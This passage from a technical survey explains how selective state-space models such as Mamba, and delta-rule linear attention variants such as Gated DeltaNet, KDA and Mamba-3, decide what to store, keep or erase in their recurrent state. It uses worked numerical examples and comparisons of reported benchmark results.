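This task makes selection easy because filler has its own symbol. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, removed that cue by asking models to recall the fifth token of a random sequence of 50, so that only its position marked it as important. A simplified Mamba, without its convolution and output gate, got 8% right, but 100% when the input also included each token's position. S4D, a fixed layer, got 8% to 9% either way. A selective layer thus needs a cue in its input,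 which a fixed layer may be unable to use.

### Gates outside the recurrence

Researchers had already described models such as H3 and Hyena as "gated" or "data-dependent", because they multiply some of their signals by factors computed from the input. If such a factor g multiplies the output of a fixed layer, the result is

```
o_t = g(x_t) · Σ_{i≤t} K_{t-i} x_i
```

The gate multiplies the fact and the filler after they have been mixed, so it scales both equally. In the example with decay 0.99, a gate of 1,000 would raise the fact from 0.0066 to 6.6 and the filler from 7.1 to 7,100. Gu and Dao therefore distinguish this kind of multiplication from selection, which changes how information passes from one position to the next. They note that even y = σ(Wx) · x, a common activation function applied to each token separately, counts as gated and data-dependent in the loose sense.

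A gate in *front* of the layer is more useful, since it can multiply filler by zero and keep it out of the sum. But this does not solve selective copying, because the state still decays at each filler step. Suppose the decay is 0.5 and x is filler that the gate has set to zero. A has weight 0.5 in the state after the sequence A B, but 0.125 after A x x B. The fixed layer therefore has no constant weight by which to recognise the data token before B. A selective layer can use a decay of 1 for filler and 0.5 for data, which gives A a weight of 0.5 in both cases. Gu and Dao made the same point about a model that masks its inputs: if the filler's vector is zero, the input is already masked, but the random spacing remains.

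Gates around a fixed layer still help when a task depends on *what* came before and not on when. In H3, one fixed layer shifts recent tokens along and another stores information for a long time, with multiplications before and after the second layer. Fu and colleagues explain how this can recall that the value 3 followed the key a:

1. The shift layer makes the previous token available at the current position.
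2. The first multiplication lets the value 3 through only if the previous token was a.
3. The long-term layer stores the 3 and outputs it at every later step.
4. The second multiplication lets this output through only when the current token is a.

Fu and colleagues tested two-layer models on sequences of 30 tokens, where the model had to recall the token that had followed a special symbol. H3 got 100% right and S4D 35.6%. Gated State Spaces, an earlier architecture, scored 6.8%, close to the 5% expected from guessing, so the shift layer and the placement of the gates both matter. H3 also did better than S4D on ordinary text. At about 125 million parameters, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a Transformer.

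Huang and colleagues proved that a single Mamba block can solve MQAR exactly even if S4D replaces its selective layer. In their construction, a short nonlinear convolution detects key-value pairs and blocks everything else. The S4D layer adds up the pairs in a state with a separate section for each key, and the output gate opens the section that matches the query. The gate can select one key's section because the items are in different channels and have not mixed. The width this construction needs grows as the number of keys times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In experiments with up to 32 keys, the S4D version also needed to be wider than Mamba, but the state sizes differed, since S4D had 4 state entries per channel and Mamba had twice as many per channel as there were keys.

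Depth offers another way around the limit. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, proved that a fixed convolution with nonlinear networks before and after it can approximate the value whose key best matches a query. With two such convolutions, a model can copy random strings, and the number of parameters it needs grows only with powers of logarithms. However, one factor in the bound is (log V)^42 for a string of V tokens, or about 10^35 when V is 1,000, so the theorem is of little use for models of practical size. The counting limit on copying also still applies, since the convolutions look back over the whole string and the model's memory must grow with it. The results do show that the fixed-decay argument applies to a single layer reading its input directly, and that other parts of a network can compensate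 for fixed decay with extra computation.

### One item held for a million tokens

Gu and Dao's other synthetic test, *induction heads*, is a longer version of the special-symbol task. The model must recall one token after a long stretch of irrelevant ones. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on other lengths. The attention column shows results for the best of three position encodings.

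| Test length | Mamba | H3 | Hyena | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 80.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 39.5% | 44.1% | 67.6% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 14.8% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| 16,384 | 100% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 100% | 7.4% | 9.8% | out of memory |

Random guessing among 16 symbols is right about 6% of the time. Attention's accuracy fell to that level even though its cache still contained the answer, so it was failing to find the right entry at unfamiliar lengths. Mamba's result shows how little a state can change over a long input. To keep half of a fact's weight over a million tokens, a constant decay would have to be about 0.9999993 per token. A selective layer can use a decay this close to 1 on filler and still overwrite its state when the special symbol appears.

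The memory load, however, is tiny, because one token from a vocabulary of 16 carries at most 4 bits, and a special symbol marks it. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model can hold many items or recognise distractors, which later tests add. Huang and colleagues call this test a simple version of induction heads. In the version of induction heads they studied, any token can be the query, and the answer is whatever followed that token's most recent earlier occurrence. The model may have to store an answer for every symbol in the vocabulary. When a symbol returns with a new successor, the model must replace that symbol's old answer and leave the others in place.

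## Mamba's input-dependent step size: overwrite, keep or ignore

Mamba keeps the state-space equations of its predecessors but computes the step size Δ and two vectors, B and C, from each token. Only the matrix A is the same for all tokens.

### From token to update

Each channel has its own list of state entries. For channel c and entry n, the update and the output are

```
h_t[c,n] = exp(Δ_t[c] · A[c,n]) · h_{t-1}[c,n] + Δ_t[c] · B_t[n] · x_t[c]
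y_t[c]   = Σ_n C_t[n] · h_t[c,n]
```

In the 350-million-parameter model on which Gu and Dao ran most of their comparisons, a layer has 2,048 channels with 16 entries each. It processes a token in these steps:

1. A short convolution mixes the token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. The result, x_t, has one number per channel.
2. Learned matrices turn x_t into one number z per channel, and the layer sets Δ = softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive.
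3. Δ sets the decay. The entries of A are negative, so exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when Δ is small and close to 0 when Δ is large.
4. The same Δ scales the write, so a token with a tiny Δ leaves almost no trace.
5. B_t has 16 numbers, one per entry, and determines where in each channel the write lands. All channels share it.
6. C_t also has 16 numbers and determines how much each entry contributes to the output.

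B and C therefore do the work of the key and the query in attention. Because B can vary separately from Δ, the layer can do more than open and close a gate:

| Δ | B for this entry | Effect on the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Overwrites the old content |
| Large | Near zero | Erases without writing |
| Small | Moderate | Ignores the token and keeps the old content |
| Small | Very large | Adds new content and keeps the old |

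The last row works because nothing limits the size of B. With A = −1, Δ = 0.01 and B = 100, an entry keeps 99% of its old value and adds x_t at full strength. Erasing is less precise than writing because all 16 entries in a channel share the same Δ. A large Δ makes all of them decay, and only differences in A can make some decay less than others.

A stays fixed from token to token because it affects the decay only through the product ΔA, which already varies with Δ. Gu and Dao start the 16 entries of A at −1, −2 and so on down to −16, and Δ at values between 0.001 and 0.1, though training can then change them. An entry of the state falls to 37% of its value after about 1/(Δ|A|) tokens, so these starting values give memories lasting from less than one token to 1,000 tokens.

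### The step size as a gate

The name "step size" comes from the continuous-time system behind these models. In the simplest case there is one entry, with A = −1 and B = 1, and the state follows

```
dh/dt = −h + x
```

The state moves toward the input x at a speed proportional to the distance between them. If x stays constant for a time Δ, the distance shrinks by the factor e^(−Δ):

```
h_t − x_t = e^(−Δ) (h_{t-1} − x_t)
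h_t = e^(−Δ) h_{t-1} + (1 − e^(−Δ)) x_t
```

Δ is thus the length of time for which a token acts on the state. Inserting Δ = ln(1 + e^z) gives

```
e^(−Δ)     = 1 / (1 + e^z)
1 − e^(−Δ) = e^z / (1 + e^z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = sigmoid(z)
```

and with g = sigmoid(z) the update becomes

```
h_t = (1 − g) h_{t-1} + g x_t
```

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input, where g is the input's weight. At z = 6, g is 0.998 and the token replaces almost all of the old state. At z = 0 the two count equally, and at z = −6 the token contributes 0.25%. Gu and Dao proved this equivalence and chose the softplus because of it.

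The average is exact only if the write is scaled by 1 − e^(−Δ). Huang and colleagues note that Mamba uses the simpler factor Δ, as in the full update above. The difference is negligible for small Δ, and at z = −6 both factors round to 0.0025. At z = 6, however, Mamba's factor is 6.0 instead of 0.998, so a strong write can add several times the input.

### Holding a value across 500 filler tokens

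Suppose one token stores a value and 500 filler tokens follow, all with the same z. A fraction (1 − g)^500 of the value survives. The table also shows longer gaps.

| z on filler | g | Left after 500 tokens | After 5,000 | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 29% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| −8 | 0.00034 | 85% | 19% | practically 0 |
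| −10 | 0.000045 | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| −12 | 0.000006 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

A gate at z = −6 lets in only 0.25% of each token, yet 500 such tokens remove 71% of the stored value. At z = −10, they remove 2%. Keeping the same fraction of the value over ten times as many tokens requires lowering z by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

The lost 71% of the weight goes to the filler, because the weights in an average add up to 1. If the filler inputs are all alike, they dominate the state. If each is +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel and leave a typical error of 0.034, while a fact of size 1 still contributes 0.29. So even a leaky gate is useful, unlike a fixed decay, as long as it opens wide for the fact.

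### Memory fades with the sum of the step sizes

When Δ differs from token to token, the decays multiply, so their exponents add. The share of an entry that survives is

```
exp( −|A| × (sum of Δ over all later tokens) )
```

Huang and colleagues proved a corresponding result for *sensitivity*, which measures how much the current state changes when an earlier input changes slightly. In S4D, the fixed layer from the previous section, Δ is always 1, so the sum of Δ is the number of tokens since that input. In Mamba, the sum grows slowly on tokens with a small Δ. If |A| times the sum never exceeds some number c, the effect of an input never falls below e^(−c) times its initial size, however long the text.

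A trained model cannot strictly meet this condition on unlimited filler. The softplus never reaches zero, so if the same filler token keeps recurring with the same Δ, the sum grows without limit. The memory then lasts on the order of 1/Δ tokens. With A = −1, a z of about −14 still preserves half of a value for a million tokens. Below about −17, the decay rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the old value stops fading.

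Huang and colleagues checked how trained models use this freedom when they recall the fifth token of a random sequence, a task they call *Keep n-th*. As the sequences grew from 10 to 50 tokens, the decays of both Mamba and S4D moved toward 1. Mamba's decays also depended on position. They were mostly near 0 before the fifth token and mostly near 1 from there on, so the layer kept overwriting its state until the fifth token arrived and then preserved it. S4D has the same decays at every position, so it could not erase the first four tokens without also losing the fifth.

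This worked only when the input included each token's position. The table compares short and long sequences for 32-channel models with one of three state sizes.

| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba with positions | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba without positions | 21–28% | 8% |
| S4D with positions | 93–94% | 8–9% |

Without a convolution, Δ in these one-layer models depended on the current token alone.

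If a selective layer has access to positions, it can also weight the past in ways that a fixed layer handles poorly. When Δ is huge before some chosen moment and almost zero afterward, a state entry forgets everything before that moment. In Huang and colleagues' simplified analysis, where Δ does not scale the write, the entry also gives equal weight to everything after that moment. Subtracting two such entries with different moments leaves only the inputs between those moments. Three entries can approximate a *Haar wavelet*, a function that is positive on the first half of a short interval, equally negative on the second half and zero elsewhere. Sums of Haar wavelets approximate functions with jumps well.

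S4D weights the past with smooth exponentials and waves, which fit a jump badly. For a function with one jump, Huang and colleagues proved that a selective layer's error can halve with every three extra state entries, while S4D's error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the state size. The theorem shows what a layer could do with suitable parameters, but not that training finds them. Its jumps also occur at preset times, whereas in a language model the content usually needs to trigger them.

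### Gates before Mamba

The formula for the one-dimensional gate is much older than Mamba. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, originally had no way to remove content from its state. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that on continuous streams with no marked boundaries between sequences, the state could grow until the network broke down. They added a forget gate so the network could learn when to reset itself. On continuous versions of standard tests, all earlier algorithms failed, including the original LSTM, but the LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

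Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived gates from a requirement about time. Inserting a few blanks between all the elements of a sequence can make a task impossible for an ordinary recurrent network. Tallec and Ollivier asked what a family of models needs so that, if it can process some input, it can also process a stretched version. In continuous time, stretching the input multiplies the state's rate of change by a factor g. Translated back into separate steps, this gives

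```
h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t · (new content)
```

A constant gate g is enough if time is stretched uniformly, but if the stretching varies, g must be a learned function of the input. The gate thus represents how much time passes at each step, as Δ does in Mamba.

This view also gives a rule for setting gates before training. For dependencies that span T tokens, g should start near 1/T, which means z ≈ −6.2 for T = 500. An LSTM with these starting values learned to copy data across delays of 500 and 2,000 steps much better than one with standard starting values. However, a gate of 1/T keeps only 37% of a value over T steps, and training must make the gate about 50 times smaller to keep 98%.

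An LSTM's gates depend on the current input and the network's previous output. Bradbury, Merity and colleagues removed the dependence on previous output in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Their QRNN computes its gates from the current token and a few before it, then applies h_t = f_t h_{t-1} + (1 − f_t) z_t, which is the same average with f in place of 1 − g. On film reviews, it trained 3.2 times as fast as an LSTM and was about as accurate (91.4% against 90.9%). When they plotted the state during one review, most entries reset at a lukewarm remark about the story and recovered about 40 tokens later, when the reviewer recommended the film.

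The Simple Recurrent Unit (SRU) has two forms. *FastFusionNet* (2019) gives equations in which the gates depend only on the input, so the update is linear in the state. In *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017), each channel's gate also depends on that channel's own previous state, so the channels can run in parallel, but the update is no longer linear. Gu and Dao regard the QRNN and the SRU as early selective state-space models with one state entry per channel and no input-dependent B or C.

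### How the parallel scan works

Making the gate independent of the state speeds up training. For one state entry, each token defines an update h → a·h + b. During training the whole text is available, so a layer can compute every a and b at once. Two updates in a row combine into a single update of the same form:

```
first (a₁, b₁), then (a₂, b₂)  =  (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)
```

Suppose four tokens have the pairs (0.5, 2), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 4). The middle two are filler and leave the state unchanged. One processor combines the first two pairs into (0.5, 2) while another combines the last two into (0.5, 4). A second round combines these results into (0.25, 5). If the state starts at 8, it ends at 0.25 × 8 + 5 = 7. Processing the tokens in order gives states of 6, 6, 6 and 7, so the final state is the same.

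This procedure is a *parallel scan*, and it also produces the intermediate states. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the number of rounds as log₂ L for L tokens, rounded up, so 16,384 tokens take 14 rounds instead of 16,384 steps. Combining updates requires multiplying decay matrices, which takes little compute only if the matrices have a simple form. Mamba's are diagonal, so each state entry needs only its own pair of numbers.

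If a gate depended on the state, the layer could not compute *a* before h_{t-1}, and two successive updates could no longer be combined into a single pair of numbers. Huang and colleagues therefore list independence from the state among the main requirements for such a layer.

*Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) used a scan to train QRNNs and SRUs up to nine times as fast. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) applied a scan to a state-space model with fixed coefficients. With larger states, writing the state to a graphics processor's main memory at every token takes far longer than the arithmetic. Gu and Dao avoided this by loading the inputs into the processor's small, fast memory, computing the decays and states there, and writing back only the outputs. The backward pass needs the states again, but recomputing them is faster than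 storing and reloading them. Their scan is 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard implementation.

### What the gate cannot depend on

The tradeoff for this speed is that a layer's state can't directly influence its gates. The same x_t always produces the same Δ, B and C, regardless of what the layer has already stored or how full its state is. An LSTM can in principle learn to treat these cases differently. In Mamba, information about the state can reach the gates only through the layer's input.

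The short convolution supplies information about the immediate past. Huang and colleagues use it in their construction for solving MQAR with a selective layer. They represent keys by vectors of length 2 and values by vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. The convolution adds the previous token's vector to twice the current one, subtracts 1 from every component and replaces negative numbers with zero. The components then come out as follows:

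| Previous token, current token | Previous token's component | Current token's component |
|---|---|---|
| Key, value | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Value, key | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Value, value | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |

A value remains linked only to the key before it. In this construction, B depends only on the components for keys, so it is zero when one value follows another, as in stretches of noise. The layer then writes nothing, which means B can also exclude filler.

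A gate can get information from further back only through earlier layers. Their outputs depend on their states, so a gate in the second layer can respond to what the first has stored. For example, Huang and colleagues show that a layer with a constant input and no decay can count tokens by adding 1 at each step, which would give the next layer the positions that the Keep n-th task requires. However, the earlier layer may already have lost the information the gate needs.

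### Whether Δ or B does the selecting

Gu and Dao call Δ the most important of the three signals. Their evidence comes from training versions of the 350-million-parameter model in which only some signals depended on the token:

| Signals that depend on the token | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B | 10.15 |
| C | 9.98 |
| Δ | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

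Making only Δ input-dependent lowers perplexity by 1.12, more than changing only B or only C. But making both B and C input-dependent lowers it by 1.81, and adding Δ to them lowers it by only another 0.41. The ablation therefore supports Gu and Dao's ranking only when one parameter is made input-dependent at a time. The 1.81 figure comes from a separate series, in which Gu and Dao varied how the layer computes Δ.

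B and C also determine how much a larger state helps. With both constant, going from one entry per channel to 16 improved perplexity from 9.88 to 9.81. When both depended on the token, the same increase improved it from 9.73 to 8.71. If B is constant, every token spreads over the 16 entries in the same proportions, so the entries hold the same inputs and differ only in how fast they forget. An input-dependent B can send different tokens to different entries.

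Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, analysed trained models and found almost no role for Δ. A Mamba channel's output is a sum with one contribution per state entry, so Bhattacharya could calculate the exact error from leaving out any set of entries. Using 1,024-token windows of prose, code and technical text, Bhattacharya compared keeping the 8 of 16 entries that contributed most on average in other windows with keeping the 8 that contributed most in the window itself.

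The measure is the second error divided by the first. This ratio is about 1 if the same entries matter in every text, and it falls as the entries that matter depend more on the text. It was between 0.44 and 0.57 in the most affected layer of each model. Bhattacharya then replaced one signal at a time with its average. The figures below are medians over the most affected group of layers in Mamba and over all layers in Mamba-2, where the choice was 64 of 128 entries.

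| Signal held at its average | Mamba 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Holding B constant removed most of the dependence on the text, while holding Δ constant changed almost nothing. When only B varied, the ratio in Mamba was 0.87, so B alone accounts for much of the effect.

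These results are compatible with Gu and Dao's because the two studies measure different things. Bhattacharya's ratio depends on *which entries within a channel* carry the output. All 16 entries in a channel share the same Δ, so a large Δ for a name or a tiny Δ for a comma scales the writes to all of them by the same factor and barely changes their ranking. Δ can change the ranking only through the decays exp(ΔA), which differ between entries. Even if Δ alone determined which tokens a layer stores, the ratio would show little of this. Perplexity, however, reflects everything a signal contributes to prediction. Gu and Dao also trained each version from scratch, so the remaining signals could partly make up for the missing one, whereas Bhattacharya changed a signal after training.

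The finding is evidence against using Δ to choose which entries to prune, as some methods do. When Bhattacharya removed half the entries of the 130-million-parameter Mamba according to Δ, its perplexity rose from 12.4 to 52.5. Removing half according to their average contribution to the output raised it only to 14.2.

B and Δ also affect filler tokens differently. Setting B to zero blocks a write, but the old content still decays. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.01, less than 1% of it survives 500 tokens, even if none of them writes. Moving Δ toward zero suppresses both the write and the decay. B can therefore replace Δ for ignoring filler only in state entries whose A is so close to zero that they hardly decay, and those entries are hard to clear.

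Trained models may rely partly on this second method. Bhattacharya scored how much each entry's membership in the top eight varied between texts, from 0 for an entry that was always or never included to 1 for one included half the time. The slowest tenth of entries scored 0.78, compared with about 0.3 for fast ones. This would be expected if B controls what enters the slow entries and their long memory preserves it. The same mechanism might explain why the model with a fixed Δ still reached a perplexity of 9.12. But neither study tested whether a language model could still carry a fact across filler with Δ held constant, which would most directly measure how much ignoring depends on Δ.

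## Finer control: channel-wise gates and erasing by key

What a token can erase depends on A_t, the matrix that multiplies the old state. In a Mamba layer, a large Δ clears one channel, which is one column of the state. Each column holds one number from every stored value, so clearing it slightly damages every fact without removing any.

### One factor per head or one per channel

Mamba-2 has the coarsest gate, a single factor α_t between 0 and 1 for all entries of a head:

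```
S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T                 (Mamba-2)
```

The key here includes the write strength Δ_t. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Mamba-2 as a simplification that gave up some expressive power for faster training.

*Gated linear attention* (GLA), from *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023), has one factor for each of the d numbers in a key:

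```
S_t = Diag(α_t) S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T           (GLA)
```

Diag(α_t) is a diagonal matrix, so each row of the state decays at its own rate. "Channel-wise" usually refers to these key channels, which are rows, whereas Mamba's channels are columns. If a model stores names in some rows and dates in others, it can clear the dates at a given token and keep the names.

This works only if the items use different rows. Suppose a state holds v_1 under the key (0.6, 0.8) and v_2 under (−0.8, 0.6). The keys are perpendicular, so querying with either key returns its value exactly. But both keys use both rows. If a gate clears the first row, the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.64 v_1 + 0.48 v_2, which is a weakened v_1 mixed with part of v_2.

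### Replacing one value

The delta rule erases by key instead of by row. It dates from 1960, and DeltaNet applies it to linear attention in two steps:

```
old = S_{t-1}^T k_t
S_t = S_{t-1} + β_t k_t (v_t − old)^T
```

The layer first reads what the state returns for the current key, then writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. Multiplying this out gives

```
S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T      (DeltaNet)
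```

where I is the identity matrix and k_t has length 1. Take the state from the first example, which holds (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and (2, 5) under (0, 1). A new token has the key (1, 0) and the value (7, 4).

| Update | Query (1, 0) returns | Query (0, 1) returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Plain addition | (10, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Forget gate of 0.5, then addition | (8.5, 4.5) | (1, 2.5) |
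| Forget gate of 0, then addition | (7, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | (5, 2.5) | (2, 5) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (7, 4) | (2, 5) |

Plain addition returns the sum of the old and new values. A head-wide forget gate cannot completely remove the old value without also removing an unrelated value. The delta rule at full strength replaces the old value and leaves the unrelated one unchanged.

The result is less clean when keys overlap. Let the second key be (0.6, 0.8), and let the state return (3, 1) and (2, 5) exactly, as before. Its rows are then (3, 1) and (0.25, 5.5). After the same update, the first query returns (7, 4), but the second returns (4.4, 6.8) instead of (2, 5). In general, a query q changes by

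```
β_t (q·k_t) (v_t − old)
```

so an overlap of 0.6 passes on 60% of the correction. A token that only erases, by writing a value of zero, does similar damage. It removes (3, 1) from the first query and 60% of (3, 1) from the second, which then returns (0.2, 4.4).

The damage depends on the difference between the new value and the stored one, so a token that repeats a stored pair changes nothing. This solves the earlier problem of repeated boilerplate, where 2,000 identical filler values added 400 to the squared error. At full strength, the delta rule stores the repeated line once, adding only 0.0001 to the error.

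### Why the delta rule needs a forget gate

Each delta update changes the state only along the direction of the current key. Clearing a state with 128 rows therefore takes at least 128 tokens, and 128 are enough only if their keys are all perpendicular. With random keys and full-strength updates, the squared size of the old content shrinks by an average of 1/128 of its remaining value per token, so it takes about 294 tokens to fall to a tenth. A forget gate of 0.1 reduces the squared size to a hundredth in a single token.

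Fast clearing matters when a text changes topic and most of the state becomes useless. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, blame the lack of it for DeltaNet's moderate results on real text. Their model, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies the whole state by a factor α_t:

```
S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T      (Gated DeltaNet)
```

With α_t near 0 the layer starts afresh, and with α_t near 1 it follows the plain delta rule.

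DeltaNet clears its memory slowly, but it still loses old facts. Filler with random keys erases a little of everything, and after 500 such tokens at full strength (β = 1), an average of (127/128)^500, or 2%, of an old fact remains. This erasure also makes the squared error from filler level off near 1, whereas under plain addition it reaches 15.6 after 2,000 tokens. To keep the fact, the layer must detect filler and lower β. At β = 0.01, 96% of the fact remains after the 500 tokens.

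Yang and colleagues trained the three designs at 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy covers common-sense tests.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 17.71 | 52.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 16.56 | 54.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.42 | 55.3% |

Adding a gate to a delta-rule model improved scores much more than adding the delta rule to a gated model. But these scores mostly measure general language ability, which may rarely require replacing a particular value.

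Erasing by key also complicates training, because A_t is no longer diagonal and multiplying such matrices generally takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues extended an algorithm that reduces this work. The product of C factors of the form I − βkk^T is the identity minus a sum of only C outer products, so a chunk of C tokens needs C pairs of vectors instead of a series of full matrices. Gated DeltaNet trained about as fast as DeltaNet, and both processed 2,000 to 3,000 fewer tokens per second than Mamba-2.

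### Combining row gates with erasure by key

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces Gated DeltaNet's single decay factor with one per row, as in GLA:

```
S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T      (KDA)
```

The table lists what one token can erase under each rule.

| Model | A_t | Can erase | Cannot erase on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | Nothing | Anything |
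| Mamba-2 | α | The whole head, in equal proportion | Any single item |
| GLA | Diag(α) | Chosen rows | An item that shares its rows with others |
| DeltaNet | I − βkk^T | What the current key returns | An item under another key, or the whole head |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkk^T) | What the current key returns, and the whole head | An item under another key, or chosen rows |
| KDA | (I − βkk^T)Diag(α) | What the current key returns, and chosen rows | An item under another key that shares its rows |

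Lindqvist and Orvieto compared four of these rules in otherwise similar models of about 340 million parameters. On ordinary tokens (those that don't complete a rare pair from earlier in the text), the prediction loss relative to softmax attention was +0.04 for DeltaNet, +0.02 for GLA, +0.01 for Gated DeltaNet and −0.02 for KDA. The more precise rules had lower loss, although the whole range is only about 6% in perplexity.

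KDA's advantage over Gated DeltaNet also appeared in larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02. Mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 points, and scores on educational tasks and information extraction rose by 2 to 4 points. The 80-billion-parameter AliceAI model uses three KDA layers for every full attention layer.

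### Mamba-3: better writes, the same gate

Mamba-3 kept one decay factor per head and has no erasure by key. Lahoti and colleagues instead changed how a head writes and added rotations:

```
S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t k̃_{t-1} v_{t-1}^T + λ_t Δ_t k̃_t v_t^T      (Mamba-3)
```

The new middle term comes from the continuous-time view of Δ_t. Mamba-2 holds the input fixed at the current token for the whole time Δ_t. Mamba-3 mixes the previous and current tokens, with a weight λ_t between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At λ_t = 1, the middle term disappears and the write matches Mamba-2's. At lower values, each step also writes the previous token a second time, so how strongly a token enters the state depends partly on the next token.

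This acts like a convolution over two tokens. Mamba-3 also adds learned constants to the keys and queries, and with both changes it no longer needs the separate short convolution of earlier models. At 440 million parameters, perplexity was 15.72 with both changes, 16.49 without the constants and 16.68 without either. Restoring the short convolution worsened perplexity slightly, to 15.85.

The tilde on k̃ marks the second change. The layer rotates pairs of key channels by angles that depend on the tokens so far, and rotates the queries to match. This is equivalent to rotating the state. Rotation lets the state track changes that decay can't express, though it erases nothing. One example is *parity*, whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If each 1 rotates the state by half a turn, the state's sign gives the parity. Mamba-3 scored 100% on this task. Without rotations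 it scored 2.3%, and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

A delta rule can also flip signs if β can reach 2, because I − 2kk^T negates the value stored under k. Gated DeltaNet with this extended range also scored 100%. *Complex KDA* (2026) allows β up to 2 and decay factors down to −1. One update can then rotate a pair of directions, which requires both β above 1 and negative decay factors.

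The third change, which is optional, lets the model write several outer products per token (four in the experiments). This adds little time during generation because generation consists mostly of reading and writing the state. Lahoti and colleagues call this version *MIMO*, for multiple inputs and outputs, and the basic version *SISO*. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet, 56.4% for Mamba-3 SISO and 57.6% for Mamba-3 MIMO. In smaller models, Mamba-3 also reached better perplexity than Mamba-2 while using half the state size. A better write can therefore make up for a smaller state, even if the forget gate stays coarse.

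### Coupled and independent gates

The rules also differ in whether one number controls both forgetting and writing. In Mamba-2, a larger Δ_t both fades the old state and strengthens the new write. In the delta rule, β_t sets how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to add. Tokens call for four combinations:

| Role of the token | Erase | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a fact, such as a new room number | Yes | Yes |
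| Adds to a list, such as another guest at a party | No | Yes |
| Ends a topic | Yes | No |
| Is filler | No | No |

A coupled gate suits the first and last rows, and the other two need independent gates.

Coupling is useful when it applies to a single key. Under the delta rule with β between 0 and 1, the updated value is a weighted average of the old and new values, so it can't grow without bound. Coupling does more harm when it applies to a whole head, because each new fact then weakens all the earlier ones. If a layer stores 16 facts in a row with a gate of 0.5, the first ends up with 0.003% of the last one's weight.

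A layer can loosen the coupling without a second gate by adjusting the size of its keys or values, as Mamba does with B. This may explain why Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 performed about as well with a constant A as with one computed from the token, even though computing A from the token lets the model combine any decay with any Δ.

### Gated DeltaNet-2: separate gates for erasing and writing

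In Gated DeltaNet and KDA, α_t is independent of β_t, but β_t still couples erasing and writing at the current key. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replaced β_t with two vectors, an erase gate b_t with one number per key channel and a write gate w_t with one per value channel:

```
S̄   = Diag(α_t) S_{t-1}
S_t = S̄ + k_t ( w_t⊙v_t − S̄^T (b_t⊙k_t) )^T      (Gated DeltaNet-2)
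```

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. If all entries of b_t and w_t equal the same β_t, the update reduces to KDA, and if the decay factors are also equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes.

In the example with perpendicular keys, setting b = 1 and w = 1 in every channel replaces (3, 1) with (7, 4). With b = 0 and w = 1, the layer adds the values and returns (10, 5). With b = 1 and w = 0, it erases the old value and returns (0, 0). So the rule covers all four rows of the table above. But it can't replace only half of a value. With b = 1 and w = (1, 0), the query returns (7, 0), because the erase gate removes both old numbers and the write gate adds only one new number.

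Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with equal state sizes:

| Recurrent model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 16.79 | 51.8% |
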